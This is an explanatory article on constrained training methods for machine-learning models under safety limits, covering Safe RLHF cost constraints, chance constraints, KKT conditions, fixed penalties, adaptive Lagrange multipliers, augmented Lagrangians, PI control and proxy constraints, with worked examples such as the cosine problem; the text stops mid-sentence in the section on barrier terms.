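# Constrained gradient methods for training machine-learning systems under safety constraints

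## What it means to train a model under a constraint

Constrained training means fitting a machine-learning model to perform as well as possible while meeting a stated limit. In ordinary training, which has no such limit, the developer defines a single number, the loss, that measures how badly the model performs, and a computer adjusts the model until the loss is small. Anything else the developer cares about, such as avoiding harm, must be part of the loss or left out of training. The mathematics comes from constrained optimisation, which engineers already use for power grids and robots. Researchers now apply it to language models, classifiers and machine controllers.

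Suppose a developer wants a chatbot's answers to be as helpful as possible while keeping their average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, at or below 0.01. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) addresses a problem of this kind with Alpaca-7B, a language model of about seven billion parameters. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The rankings were kept separate because the two qualities can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, and a single ranking would leave each crowdworker to decide which matters more. Dai and colleagues used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harm and puts the border between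 safe and unsafe at zero. They then trained the chatbot to maximise average reward while keeping average cost within a limit.

In symbols, the problem is to

minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ 0.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The objective f measures poor performance; for the chatbot, it is the negative of average helpfulness. The constraint function g is the average harm score minus the constraint level, 0.01, so the requirement is met exactly when g(θ) ≤ 0. The feasible set contains all parameter settings that meet the requirement. If there are several requirements, each has its own constraint function, and a feasible point must satisfy all of them.

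Nearly all large models learn by some version of gradient descent, which repeats the update

θ ← θ − η∇f(θ).

The gradient ∇f(θ) lists how fast f rises as each parameter rises, and the step size η is a small positive number, so each update moves the parameters a little way downhill. Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning it uses values and slopes but not curvature. The update does not include the constraint function g, so it does nothing to keep the parameters in the feasible set when the downhill path leads out of it. Every method of constrained training makes the step depend on g in some way.

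A developer would give up part of a soft requirement for enough extra performance, but would not make that trade with a hard constraint. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) observe in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* that feasibility often takes priority over performance. For example, a classifier that is meant to be fair is no use as one unless it meets the fairness requirement, however accurate it is. Deep learning practitioners nevertheless commonly add the constraint function g(θ) to the loss f(θ) with a fixed coefficient c, and minimise f(θ) + c·g(θ). This fixed penalty lets training accept more harm in exchange for a large enough reduction in loss, even though the developer wanted a firm limit on harm.

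### Average harm, frequent harm, any harm

A developer who says that a model "must not be harmful" has not yet stated a constraint, and there is more than one way to finish the sentence. The chatbot's limit is on expected harm:

E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is a prompt from some distribution of prompts, y is the model's answer, C is the harm score and E is the average over both. Dai and colleagues did not start from this form. Their first formulation required a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt, and they relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that they used, offers no straightforward way to guarantee the safety of all possible answers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for the same retreat. The difficulty is more than technical. A language model that samples its words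 gives almost every string some probability, however small, so the literal rule is close to unattainable.

The relaxation lets very safe answers offset harmful ones in the average, a problem that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls safety compensation. Suppose a model's answer to one prompt has a cost of −10 and its answer to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, well below zero, but the second answer is unsafe. Peng and colleagues also took a language model whose average cost was already below the threshold although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, as one would expect, because the limit was already met and nothing pushed the cost down.

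Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a low average can coexist with frequent failures even when harm is never negative. For example, if harm is 0.2 on 5% of prompts and zero on the rest, the average is 0.01. That meets the chatbot's limit, yet one prompt in twenty produces harm at twice a threshold of 0.1. The average limit still gives some protection here, because by Markov's inequality a quantity that is never negative and averages 0.01 can exceed 0.1 at most 10% of the time. Even this weak bound doesn't apply to costs that can fall below zero, like those of Dai and colleagues.

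If frequency is what matters, the developer can limit it directly, with a bound on the probability of harm:

P(C(x, y) > τ) ≤ α.

In optimisation, this is called a chance constraint. The threshold τ is the level above which harm is unacceptable, and α is the largest share of cases in which the developer will tolerate such harm. Entesari and Fazlyab use this form for fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data and can make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. They pair each prompt in a set with a safe answer and measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability of that answer. In their main experiments, the drop may exceed 0.1 on at most 5% of the prompts. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, sets limits that an operator might recognise more readily. A model that reads images and text should give real help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at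 most 10% of legitimate ones. Han's limits show how close the two forms can be, because the average of a score that is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise is the rate of harm.

Gradient descent cannot use a count of failures directly, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as an example passes the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count with a ramp that never lies below it. With their settings, an example contributes 0 if its safe answer has lost nothing, 0.5 at a loss of 0.05, 1 at the threshold of 0.1 and 2 at a loss of 0.2. If the ramp averages at most 0.05, then at most 5% of the examples can be past the threshold. The substitute also rejects some models that meet the original limit, such as one with a loss of 0.2 on exactly 5% of the prompts and none on the rest, for which the ramp averages 0.1. However, the ramp reflects how bad the failures are, whereas a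 chance constraint alone counts a failure just past the threshold the same as a catastrophe.

Some requirements leave no room for a tolerated share. A specification constraint then takes the form

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every input x in a given set.

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a credit model whose prediction should hardly change when only the applicant's gender changes. A limit on the average change would let the model treat most applicants evenly and a small group very unevenly. Boero and colleagues also point out that several requirements can each hold on average even though no region of the inputs satisfies all of them together. Their own rule must hold with probability one over the distribution that produces the data, which exempts inputs that the distribution never produces. In robust optimisation, an older field, the rule instead covers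 only the set of cases that the designer specifies.

A rule for every answer can also look like an average. Peng and colleagues replace the cost by its positive part, max(C, 0), and require

E[max(C(x, y), 0)] ≤ 0.

Safe answers now count as zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, the new average is 2.5, and the model correctly fails. A quantity that is never negative averages zero only if it is zero with probability one, so the formula expresses the strict rule exactly. The formula does not make the rule easier to satisfy, and proving that a trained network obeys a rule on a whole set of inputs requires separate methods.

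### When the limit applies, and to what

None of these formulas specifies when the limit has to hold. For the chatbot, only the finished model has to meet it, because the thousands of intermediate versions never talk to a user. Alpaca-7B also gave harmful answers before Dai and colleagues began, so their training could make it safer but had little existing safety to preserve.

A quadrotor that recomputes its flight plan many times a second may have to act on whatever solution is ready. Wang and Fazlyab (2025), in *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP*, therefore require anytime feasibility, which means that an algorithm interrupted at any point still returns a solution that meets the constraints, even if a better one exists. Most standard methods don't guarantee this. IPOPT, a widely used solver, may pass through infeasible points and reach feasibility only when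 it converges, and penalty methods deliberately relax the constraints. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, treat the optimiser as a dynamical system and require forward invariance, which means that a path that starts in the feasible set never leaves it. One application they have in mind is running the algorithm directly on a physical plant, where an infeasible step is unsafe.

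Anytime feasibility requires a feasible starting point, or at least a quick way to reach one. Entesari and Fazlyab get theirs from the way they measure harm. They compare each safe answer with the same answer under the starting model, so the starting model itself has lost nothing on any prompt. The ramp is therefore zero on every prompt, and the constraint function begins at −0.05. The model is feasible when fine-tuning starts, and fine-tuning must keep it feasible. However, the limit is relative, so an unsafe starting model would also pass.

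Constraints also differ in whether they restrict a model's weights or its behaviour. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) includes an example of each. In the first, a small network is trained to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active, so that it takes up less memory. Anyone can verify this by counting the active weights, and the count will be the same after deployment. In the second, a classifier has to give one of its two classes an average probability of at least 70%. That average depends on the data as well as the weights, so new data can change it even if the weights stay fixed.

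Most safety constraints limit a model's behaviour rather than its parameters directly. Both kinds can be written as g(θ) ≤ 0, because the parameters determine the model's behaviour on given inputs. For behavioural constraints, however, the developer can only estimate g from a sample of prompts, often using a cost model that may itself be wrong. Behaviour can also change without training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the base model frozen and adjusts the balance of reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

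### Multipliers, KKT points and constraint qualifications

The gradient of f is zero at an unconstrained minimum, but under a constraint the best feasible point often lies on the edge of the feasible set, where f would still decrease if the point could move past the limit. For example, minimising f(x) = (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1 gives x = 1, because the unconstrained minimum at x = 2 is not feasible. At x = 1, f has slope −2 and the constraint function x − 1 has slope 1.

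A Lagrange multiplier λ is a weight on the constraint function, never negative, that makes the two slopes cancel. It enters through the Lagrangian,

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λg(θ).

In the small example λ = 2, because −2 + 2 × 1 = 0. The multiplier also measures how quickly the best attainable value of f falls as the limit loosens. If the limit moves from 1 to 1.01, that value falls from 1 to 0.9801, a drop of about 2 × 0.01. With a larger multiplier, the same small change in the limit would lower the value more, and with a multiplier of zero it would have no first-order effect.

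A point where the slopes balance in this way is a KKT point, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. With several constraints the balance reads

∇f(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(θ) = 0,

and three further conditions go with it. The point must be feasible, no multiplier may be negative, and each product λᵢgᵢ(θ) must be zero. The condition on the products means that only active constraints, those exactly at their limit, can carry weight. A limit with room to spare exerts no force.

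Every good solution ought to be a KKT point, and there are exceptions. Consider minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is feasible, so it is the solution. But the slope of f there is 1, the slope of x² is 0, and no multiplier makes 1 + λ × 0 vanish. A constraint qualification is a condition that excludes such cases. The one that recurs in this field is the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition, MFCQ for short, which for inequality constraints requires that at each feasible point there be a direction d with

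∇gᵢ(θ)·d < 0 for every active constraint i.

The condition means that from any point on the edge of the feasible set, some direction leads into the interior, away from all the active constraints at once. If it holds at a local minimum, multipliers exist and the minimum is a KKT point. Allibhoy and Cortés also use an extended version that covers violated constraints, so that a path starting outside the feasible set has a direction that reduces all the violations together. They also list a stricter alternative, LICQ, which requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent.

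These conditions can fail in ordinary safety problems. Suppose a model is exactly at its limits on both harmful help and needless refusals, and the two gradients point in opposite directions. Any change that lowers one rate then raises the other, so no direction d exists. A similar problem arises when a smooth harm score that cannot be negative is given a limit of exactly zero. Every feasible model is then at the minimum of the score, where the gradient is zero, as in the example with x². A small positive limit such as 0.01 avoids this, which is a mathematical reason to tolerate a small amount of harm even when one would prefer none.

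### A problem that no fixed penalty solves

Ramirez and colleagues work with an example, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova, that is small enough to solve by hand and awkward enough to expose the weaknesses of several methods. The problem is to

minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2.

On this interval, cos x falls and sin x rises as x increases. Minimizing cos x therefore means making x as large as the constraint sin x ≤ 0.5 allows, which is x = π/6, or about 0.524. At that point the objective is 0.866, the slope of cos x is −0.5 and the slope of sin x is 0.866, so the multiplier is 0.5/0.866 = 0.577. MFCQ holds because decreasing x lowers sin x.

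The example also shows that a KKT point need not be a solution. At x = 0, the slope of cos x is zero and the constraint is satisfied with strict inequality, so x = 0 is a KKT point with multiplier zero. But it is the worst feasible point, because cos x is at its maximum there.

If we replace the constraint with a fixed penalty, we minimise cos x + c·sin x for some coefficient c ≥ 0. The second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative across the interval except possibly at its right-hand end, so the sum is lowest at an endpoint. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the minimum is therefore at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint is badly violated. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where the constraint holds with a wide margin but the objective is at its worst. If c = 1, both endpoints are minima.

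| Value of cos x + c·sin x | c = 0.5 | c = 0.577 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at x = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| at x = π/6, the solution | 1.116 | 1.155 | 1.366 | 1.866 |
| at x = π/2 | 0.5 | 0.577 | 1 | 2 |
| Minimiser | π/2 | π/2 | 0 and π/2 | 0 |

The method fails even with the correct multiplier, c = 0.577. The slope of the sum is then zero at π/6, as the KKT balance requires, but the sum is at its maximum there, so the solution is the worst point in the interval for a method that minimizes the sum.

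Whether minimising a weighted sum can reach a given trade-off between objective and constraint depends on the shape of the trade-off curve. Suppose the two quantities are cos x and sin x, with x between 0 and π/2. Plotted against each other, they trace a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum of them is like sliding a straight line towards the origin until it is about to leave the curve, with the coefficient setting the line's tilt. Because the curve bulges outward, the last point of contact is always one of its ends. In general, a weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs on the curve's convex envelope, which has the shape of a string pulled tight underneath the curve, whereas a stated limit can pick out any point on the curve.

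Convex problems don't have this difficulty. If f and g are both bowl-shaped, so is f + λg, and a point where its slope is zero is its lowest point. In the earlier problem, using the multiplier 2 as the penalty weight gives (x − 2)² + 2x, whose minimum is at x = 1, the constrained solution. But this method requires knowing the multiplier beforehand, and training a neural network is not a convex problem.

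Classical penalty methods, which penalise only violations, also handle the cosine problem. For example, minimising cos x + 50·max(0, sin x − 0.5)² gives x ≈ 0.530, slightly past the limit, and the error shrinks as the coefficient grows. Ramirez and colleagues count these as proper constrained methods and exempt them from their criticism, which is of penalties that multiply the constraint function itself by a fixed coefficient.

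### The argument over penalties and constraints

The cosine example proves that a fixed penalty can be incapable of finding the solution, but it does not show how often this happens in real networks. Ramirez and colleagues concede that checking would require knowing the trade-off curve near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem. Their experiments mostly address a more practical problem, that choosing coefficients takes a lot of work. A coefficient sets the rate at which one quantity is traded for another, and the two may have different units. The developer knows what level the model should reach but has to guess the coefficient that will produce it.

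For the digit network with at most half of its weights active, Ramirez and colleagues searched for the penalty coefficient by repeatedly halving the range. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights active, and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. They settled on 0.221, which left 50.5% active, and accepted this as within one percentage point of the limit. A usable fixed penalty therefore existed, but finding it took seven full training runs. They also write that overshooting the limit hurts performance, but training accuracy was 99.97% with a quarter of the weights and 99.99% with half of them, a difference too small to support the claim.

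The classifier with the 70% requirement is a better example. None of the 20 coefficients tried, from 0 to 100, hit the target. A coefficient of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next, 2.15, gave 75% and cut accuracy to 74%. A Lagrange multiplier that adjusted itself during training hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy and about 5% more computing time per run. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a working coefficient. The comparison shows that, on a linear model with 400 data points, the multiplier worked over a wide range of step sizes, while the coefficient had to fall within a narrow range.

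Their remaining argument is about accountability and does not depend on any experiment. If developers relax a stated limit from 0.01 to 0.02, a reviewer can see the change and question it, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient has the same effect but looks like routine tuning. A language model that was supposed to give no unsafe answers may end up giving a few in exchange for some helpfulness, with no record that anyone agreed to this. Han describes this as normal in safety training by reinforcement learning, where developers arrive at a balance "that nobody chose" by repeatedly training, evaluating and adjusting the weight on harm.

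Han's results also show a large gap between stating a limit and enforcing it. A limit constrains a measured quantity, so it can be only as reliable as the measurement. After standard training without limits, the model helped with 8.9% of harmful test prompts. Adding the limits in the obvious way reduced this only to 7.6%, while also correcting the harm scores reduced it to 4.8%.

Ramirez and colleagues would use a penalty when the quantity is a preference or one goal among several, because the developer then wants a trade-off, and a hard limit would draw a sharper line between acceptable and unacceptable than the problem warrants. They would also use one for regularisers, the terms that developers add to keep a model simple, and for proxy measures with no meaningful threshold. A developer who cannot say why the limit on harm should be 0.01 and not 0.03 may be in that position without noticing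 it. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a fixed penalty is simpler to program and often gives a serviceable result after moderate tuning, while constrained training can oscillate or diverge. They do not think this justifies softening a non-negotiable requirement, since the penalised problem is just as noisy and nonconvex. They add that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data, but so may one enforced by a penalty.

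## Lagrange multipliers that adjust during training

With a fixed penalty, the developer has to guess the coefficient before training starts. The dominant approach to constrained deep learning keeps the weighted sum f(θ) + λg(θ) but adjusts the weight λ during training. The weight rises while the model violates the limit and falls while the model is strictly within it. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which λ stays constant.

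### Gradient descent-ascent

Each round of training makes two updates. The first changes the multiplier,

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ g(θ)),

and the second uses the new multiplier to move the model downhill on the weighted sum:

θ ← θ − η_θ(∇f(θ) + λ∇g(θ)).

The method is called gradient descent-ascent because the model descends the Lagrangian f + λg while the multiplier λ ascends it. The multiplier's updates follow g, which is the slope of the Lagrangian with respect to λ. The developer chooses a step size η_θ for the model and a step size η_λ, called the dual step size, for the multiplier. The multiplier usually starts at zero.

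For the chatbot whose average harm score must not exceed 0.01, a current score of 0.03 makes g 0.02, and a dual step size of 0.5 raises λ by 0.01. If the score later drops to 0.004, g is −0.006 and λ falls by 0.003. Taking the maximum with zero keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward harm.

If the model's parameters and λ both stop changing, they are at a KKT point. A positive λ stops changing only when g is zero, and a λ of zero stays there only when g is zero or negative, so the constraint is satisfied in both cases. The parameters stop changing only when the gradients of the objective and the λ-weighted constraint cancel. In the convex problem of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, the updates converge to x = 1 and λ = 2 if the steps are small enough. For nonconvex problems, the convergence guarantee is narrower. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent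 (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, explain that it covers only solutions where the model's parameters also locally minimise the Lagrangian with the multiplier held at its final value, which excludes some good solutions.

### Why the cosine example does not settle

Minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5 has its solution at x = π/6, about 0.524, with a multiplier of 0.577. If training starts at x = 0.6 and λ = 0, with a step size of 0.01 for x and 0.3 for λ, the constraint function is sin 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.065, so λ rises to 0.019. The slope of cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5) is then −sin 0.6 + 0.019 cos 0.6 = −0.549, and x moves to 0.605, further past the limit. It turns back only once λ exceeds tan x, which is 0.68 at x = 0.6. λ keeps rising until x returns to π/6. By then λ is well above 0.577, so x continues into the feasible set. There λ falls until x eventually turns round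 and the cycle begins again.

Overshooting does harm near the solution of this problem because each swing is larger than the last. This happens because the Lagrangian, like the fixed penalty, is concave in x for every multiplier, with a second derivative of −1.155 at the solution. In a small cluster of points (x, λ) around the solution, the multiplier update shifts each point's λ by an amount that depends only on x, which slants the cluster without changing its area. The update of x then stretches the cluster by a factor of 1 + 1.155η_θ, so its area grows in every round, whatever the dual step size, and the cluster can't shrink onto the solution. In the convex problem the second derivative is 2, so the factor is 1 − 2η_θ and the area shrinks.

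When Ramirez and colleagues ran the plain updates on this problem with various limits in place of 0.5, x either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at an end of the interval. At x = 0, the KKT point that is also the worst feasible choice, λ falls to zero and nothing moves x away. At x = π/2, the constraint is badly violated and λ keeps growing, but it has no effect on x because it multiplies the slope of sin x, which is zero there. Ramirez and colleagues recommend watching for a multiplier that never stops growing, since it often means that no model can satisfy the constraint. In this problem, however, the multiplier can grow forever even though the constraint is easy to satisfy.

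### The augmented Lagrangian

The standard repair adds a quadratic term to the Lagrangian:

cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5) + (c/2)(sin x − 0.5)².

At the solution, sin x is 0.5, so the new term and its slope are both zero. The KKT point therefore stays where it was, and only the curvature changes. The new term's second derivative at π/6 is c·cos²(π/6) = 0.75c, which brings the total to 0.75c − 1.155. This is positive once c exceeds about 1.54. The solution is then a local minimum of the augmented sum at the right multiplier, the cluster of nearby points shrinks in every round, and the path settles for small enough steps.

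For a general inequality constraint, the model update becomes

θ ← θ − η_θ(∇f(θ) + max(0, λ + c·g(θ))∇g(θ)).

The model takes an ordinary Lagrangian step, but with a multiplier that already includes a response to the current violation. The maximum switches the constraint off once the model is far enough inside the feasible set, so the quadratic term doesn't push the model further in.

The classical quadratic penalty has the same squared term but no multiplier. It pushes x back only when the constraint is violated, which is why its minimum in the cosine problem lay slightly past the limit. In the augmented version, λ supplies that push, so the violation can vanish while c stays moderate. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives this as the method's main advantage, because very large coefficients make a problem ill-conditioned. The loss surface becomes very steep in directions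 that change g but stays shallow in directions that don't, so a step small enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress along the shallow ones.

The coefficient c therefore has to be large enough to make the surface curve upwards at the solution and small enough to keep training fast. The lower threshold depends on the solution, which isn't known beforehand. For the cosine problem with a limit of ε, the threshold is (1 − ε²)^(−3/2). It is 1.02 for a limit of 0.1, 1.54 for the original limit of 0.5 and 4.63 for 0.8, and it rises without bound as the limit approaches 1.

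### PI control of the multiplier

Many practitioners leave the Lagrangian alone and change the multiplier update instead. They borrow the proportional-integral (PI) controller, which engineers use to hold a temperature or a speed at a set value. Writing g_t for the constraint function at round t, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ g_t + κ(g_t − g_(t−1))).

The extra term responds to the change in the violation. If the violation is shrinking, the term is negative, which reduces how far λ overshoots. If the violation is growing, λ rises sooner than it otherwise would.

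In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) developed a PI controller called νPI and reported that it reliably steadied the multipliers in their experiments. They also give theoretical and empirical reasons why momentum, the usual way to improve a gradient method, fails to steady them. A multiplier's gradient is the constraint violation, and momentum carries past gradients forward, so old violations keep pushing λ after the model has corrected them.

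*M-HOF-Opt* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies feedback control more loosely, adjusting the weights of the terms in an image model's loss once per pass through the data. The controller's targets tighten as the losses improve, so it chooses the weights automatically but does not enforce a limit set by a developer.

PI control worked well for years without much theory behind it. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien then showed that it amounts to the augmented Lagrangian method. The equivalence is easiest to see for an equality constraint, where the multiplier may be negative and the update needs no maximum with zero. Summing all the updates since the start turns the terms η_λ g_t into a running total of violations, while the differences g_t − g_(t−1) cancel in pairs and leave only the latest value of g. Apart from a constant set by the starting point, the multiplier is therefore the running total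 plus κ times the current violation. The augmented Lagrangian's model update uses the same quantity, with c in place of κ. If κ = c and the starting values match, the two methods produce identical sequences of models, even when the model is updated by an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each gradient using earlier ones.

The two methods match less closely for inequality constraints. The augmented Lagrangian sets negative multipliers to zero at two places in each round and PI control does so at one, so their paths differ. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, under standard conditions including LICQ, both methods still settle at the same points. With small enough steps and κ above a threshold, every strict local solution that meets the conditions attracts nearby paths, and no point that isn't a local solution of the constrained problem does. The result is local, so it does not guarantee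 that training from an arbitrary start will reach a useful point.

The equivalence also depends on taking one model step per multiplier update. If the model takes several steps while λ stays fixed, only the first responds to the current violation. The others descend on the ordinary Lagrangian, which in the cosine problem slopes downward away from the solution on both sides. Optimisers that use second derivatives also break the equivalence, because the two methods have the same gradients but different curvature. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in both cases.

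Ramirez and colleagues tested PI control on the cosine problem with eight limits from 0.1 to 0.8. They used the step sizes of the worked example and a κ of 12, and x reached the solution within 1,000 rounds every time. One value of κ was enough because 12 exceeds the threshold for all eight limits. The threshold formula also suggests that the same setting would fail for limits above about 0.9. Eliminating the overshoot requires a larger κ than convergence does. For a limit of 0.5 and these step sizes, a small-step calculation gives a κ of about 14, compared with 1.54 for convergence.

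### Tuning and cost

Adjusting the multiplier during training took less tuning than using a fixed penalty coefficient for the classifier that must give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues drew its data points from four clusters in a plane, two for each class. A straight line separates the classes, so without the constraint the linear model reaches 99.75% accuracy with an average probability of 50%. Raising the average to 70% forces it to misclassify some points. They tried the same 20 numbers first as penalty coefficients, none of which hit the target, and then as dual step sizes, 15 of which did.

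The five smallest dual step sizes missed the target. One was zero, which never moves the multiplier, and with a step size of 0.001 the average had reached only 60% after all 10,000 training steps. In the successful runs the multiplier ended at about 1.83, between 1 and 2.15, where a finer sweep of coefficients might have succeeded. Ramirez and colleagues did not try 1.83 as a fixed coefficient. The developer would have had to train repeatedly to find that number, whereas the adjusting multiplier reached it in a single run from any of 15 starting choices.

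Five of the 15 successes finished slightly below the required 70%, between 69.93% and 69.99%. They counted as successes because the experiment accepted any result within one percentage point of the requirement. A developer who treats 70% as a hard constraint would have to aim slightly above it.

Training took only slightly longer. Over five runs of each kind, the median training time rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds for this classifier, or 5.2%. For the digit network that may keep at most half of its weights active, it rose from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes, or 1.6%. Both increases are about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. The multiplier update needs only the value of g, which training computes anyway, so the percentage increase should shrink further as models grow.

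Ready-made software has also reduced the programming work. *Cooper* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library of the same name for PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building neural networks in research. The user writes a function that returns the loss and the amount by which each constraint is violated, then picks one optimiser for the model and another for the multipliers. Cooper alternates between the two updates and can save the multipliers along with the model, so that an interrupted run can resume. It offers plain descent-ascent, the augmented Lagrangian, quadratic penalties and νPI. Its predecessor for TensorFlow, TFCO, no longer has active maintainers. Cooper multiplies the damping coefficient by the dual step size, which could mislead a newcomer. In the cosine experiment, Ramirez and colleagues entered 40 to obtain a κ of 12.

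### Constraints that have no useful gradient

The 70% requirement limits an average probability, which changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Many real requirements limit a count, such as the share of applicants a classifier accepts. The gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so the term λ∇g(θ) contributes nothing to the parameter update.

The usual remedy is a substitute with a usable gradient, like the ramp that Entesari and Fazlyab use in place of their count of failures. Because the ramp is never less than the count, it enforces a stricter rule than the developer asked for. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, noticed that only the model update needs the substitute, because the multiplier update requires only the value of g, not its gradient. They therefore use the substitute, which they call a proxy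 constraint, to update the model, and the true count to update the multiplier, which sets how much weight the constraint gets.

With one constraint, the model descends on

(1 − w)f(θ) + w·g̃(θ),

where g̃ is the proxy and the weight w lies between 0 and 1. The weight rises while the true g is positive and falls while it is negative. The two updates no longer work on the same function, which complicates the theory. To obtain their guarantee, Cotter and colleagues replace the simple update of w with one that must do well in hindsight against every rule of the form "wherever you chose this weight, choose that one instead".

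They tested the method on census data, predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifier had to identify high earners in each of four groups at no less than 95% of the rate for high earners overall. Without constraints, the test error was 14.2% and the classifier identified Black high earners at 81.6% of the overall rate. Using the stand-in in both updates raised that figure to 111% and the error to 15.5%, which shows that an overly strict stand-in can reduce accuracy. Using it only in the model update returned the error to 14.2% and brought the figure to 94.9%. The figure was 95.0% on the training data, so the constraint held there but failed very slightly on new people.

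### Guarantees for a random mixture of models

Each result for the constrained classifiers came from a mixture of three models, from which the system picks one at random for each person. Cotter and colleagues use a mixture because of how they analyse the Lagrangian. They treat training as a game in which one player picks θ to make f + λg small and the other picks λ to make it large. A solution is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing their own choice alone. Such a pair exists under mild conditions in a convex problem, but may not exist in a nonconvex one.

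The cosine problem has none. For any given λ the first player faces the fixed-penalty problem, so the best choice is x = π/2 when λ is below 1 and x = 0 when it is above. The second player then wants to raise λ in the first case and lower it in the second. At λ = 1 the players can reach a stand-off if the first one tosses a coin between the two ends. Half the time x is 0 and sin x is 0, and half the time x is π/2 and sin x is 1. The average of sin x is 0.5, exactly at the limit. The average of cos x is also 0.5, well below the 0.866 that the best single feasible x achieves. (The difference is this problem's duality gap.)

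The coin toss satisfies the constraint only on average, because half of the time it selects a model that violates the constraint badly. This may be tolerable when the constraint concerns rates across a population, such as the shares of men and women that a bank accepts. It is much harder to defend when the constraint limits harm, because the users who get the violating model are exposed to more harm than the constraint allows.

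Cotter and colleagues prove that a suitable random mixture of the models saved during training nearly satisfies the true constraints on average. The mixture also performs nearly as well as the best single model that meets the stricter proxy constraints. A mixture of hundreds of networks would be unusable, so they add a second stage that measures each saved model's loss and constraints, then solves a small linear programme for the best probability of using each model. With m constraints, at most m + 1 models have a positive probability, so the cosine problem needs at most two.

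For neural networks, the proof assumes a procedure that gets close to the global minimum of a nonconvex function, and no one has such a procedure. Practitioners use stochastic gradient descent instead, and Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then no longer holds. Gradient descent does keep the guarantee if the loss and the proxies are convex, as they are for linear models with standard losses, even though the true constraints are not convex.

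Many applications can't use a random classifier, so *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compared mixtures with single models, for which it offers no guarantee. One task was to predict who would sign up for a bank's product, with the rate of predicted sign-ups in five age groups tied to the overall rate. When both updates used the proxies, the last model of the run predicted the same answer for everyone. When only the model update used them, the best single model was chosen by its loss and violations on the training data. On the test data, it had an error of 9.3% and met the constraints, while the small mixture from the same method had an error of 9.5% and narrowly missed them. The gap is too small to prove much, but on this task the mixture's guarantee brought no practical benefit over choosing carefully among the saved models.

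### Violations during training

None of these methods keeps the model feasible while it learns. With plain descent-ascent, violations are unavoidable if λ starts at zero and the solution needs a positive value, because λ rises only when g is positive. For λ to reach 0.577 with a dual step size of 0.3, the violations must add up to at least 0.577/0.3 = 1.92. A larger dual step size reduces this total but tends to make the swings stronger. Starting λ above zero helps if the value is about right. Choosing that value involves some of the same guesswork as setting a fixed penalty, but later updates can correct a bad guess.

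PI control can raise λ before the model crosses the limit, because it responds as g rises towards zero, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will stay within the limit. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien warn that repeated moves in and out of the feasible set can be critical where violations disrupt a physical system or compromise safety. These moves matter much less when, as with the chatbot, only the finished model has to meet the limit. Even then, training can end while the model is oscillating and leave it outside the feasible set, so the developer has to measure the constraint again on the version that will be deployed.

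## Barrier terms added to the loss

A multiplier that starts at zero does nothing until the model breaks its limit. A barrier term pushes back earlier. It adds to the loss a quantity that grows without bound as the model nears the edge of the feasible set from inside, so descending the loss also means staying clear of the edge. The usual choice is a logarithm. Instead of solving the constrained problem directly, training minimises

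B(θ) = f(θ) − μ log(−g(θ)),

where μ is a small positive coefficient. For a feasible model, −g(θ) is the slack, the amount by which the model stays under its limit. As the slack shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls to minus infinity and B rises to plus infinity.

### A multiplier set by the slack

The gradient of B is

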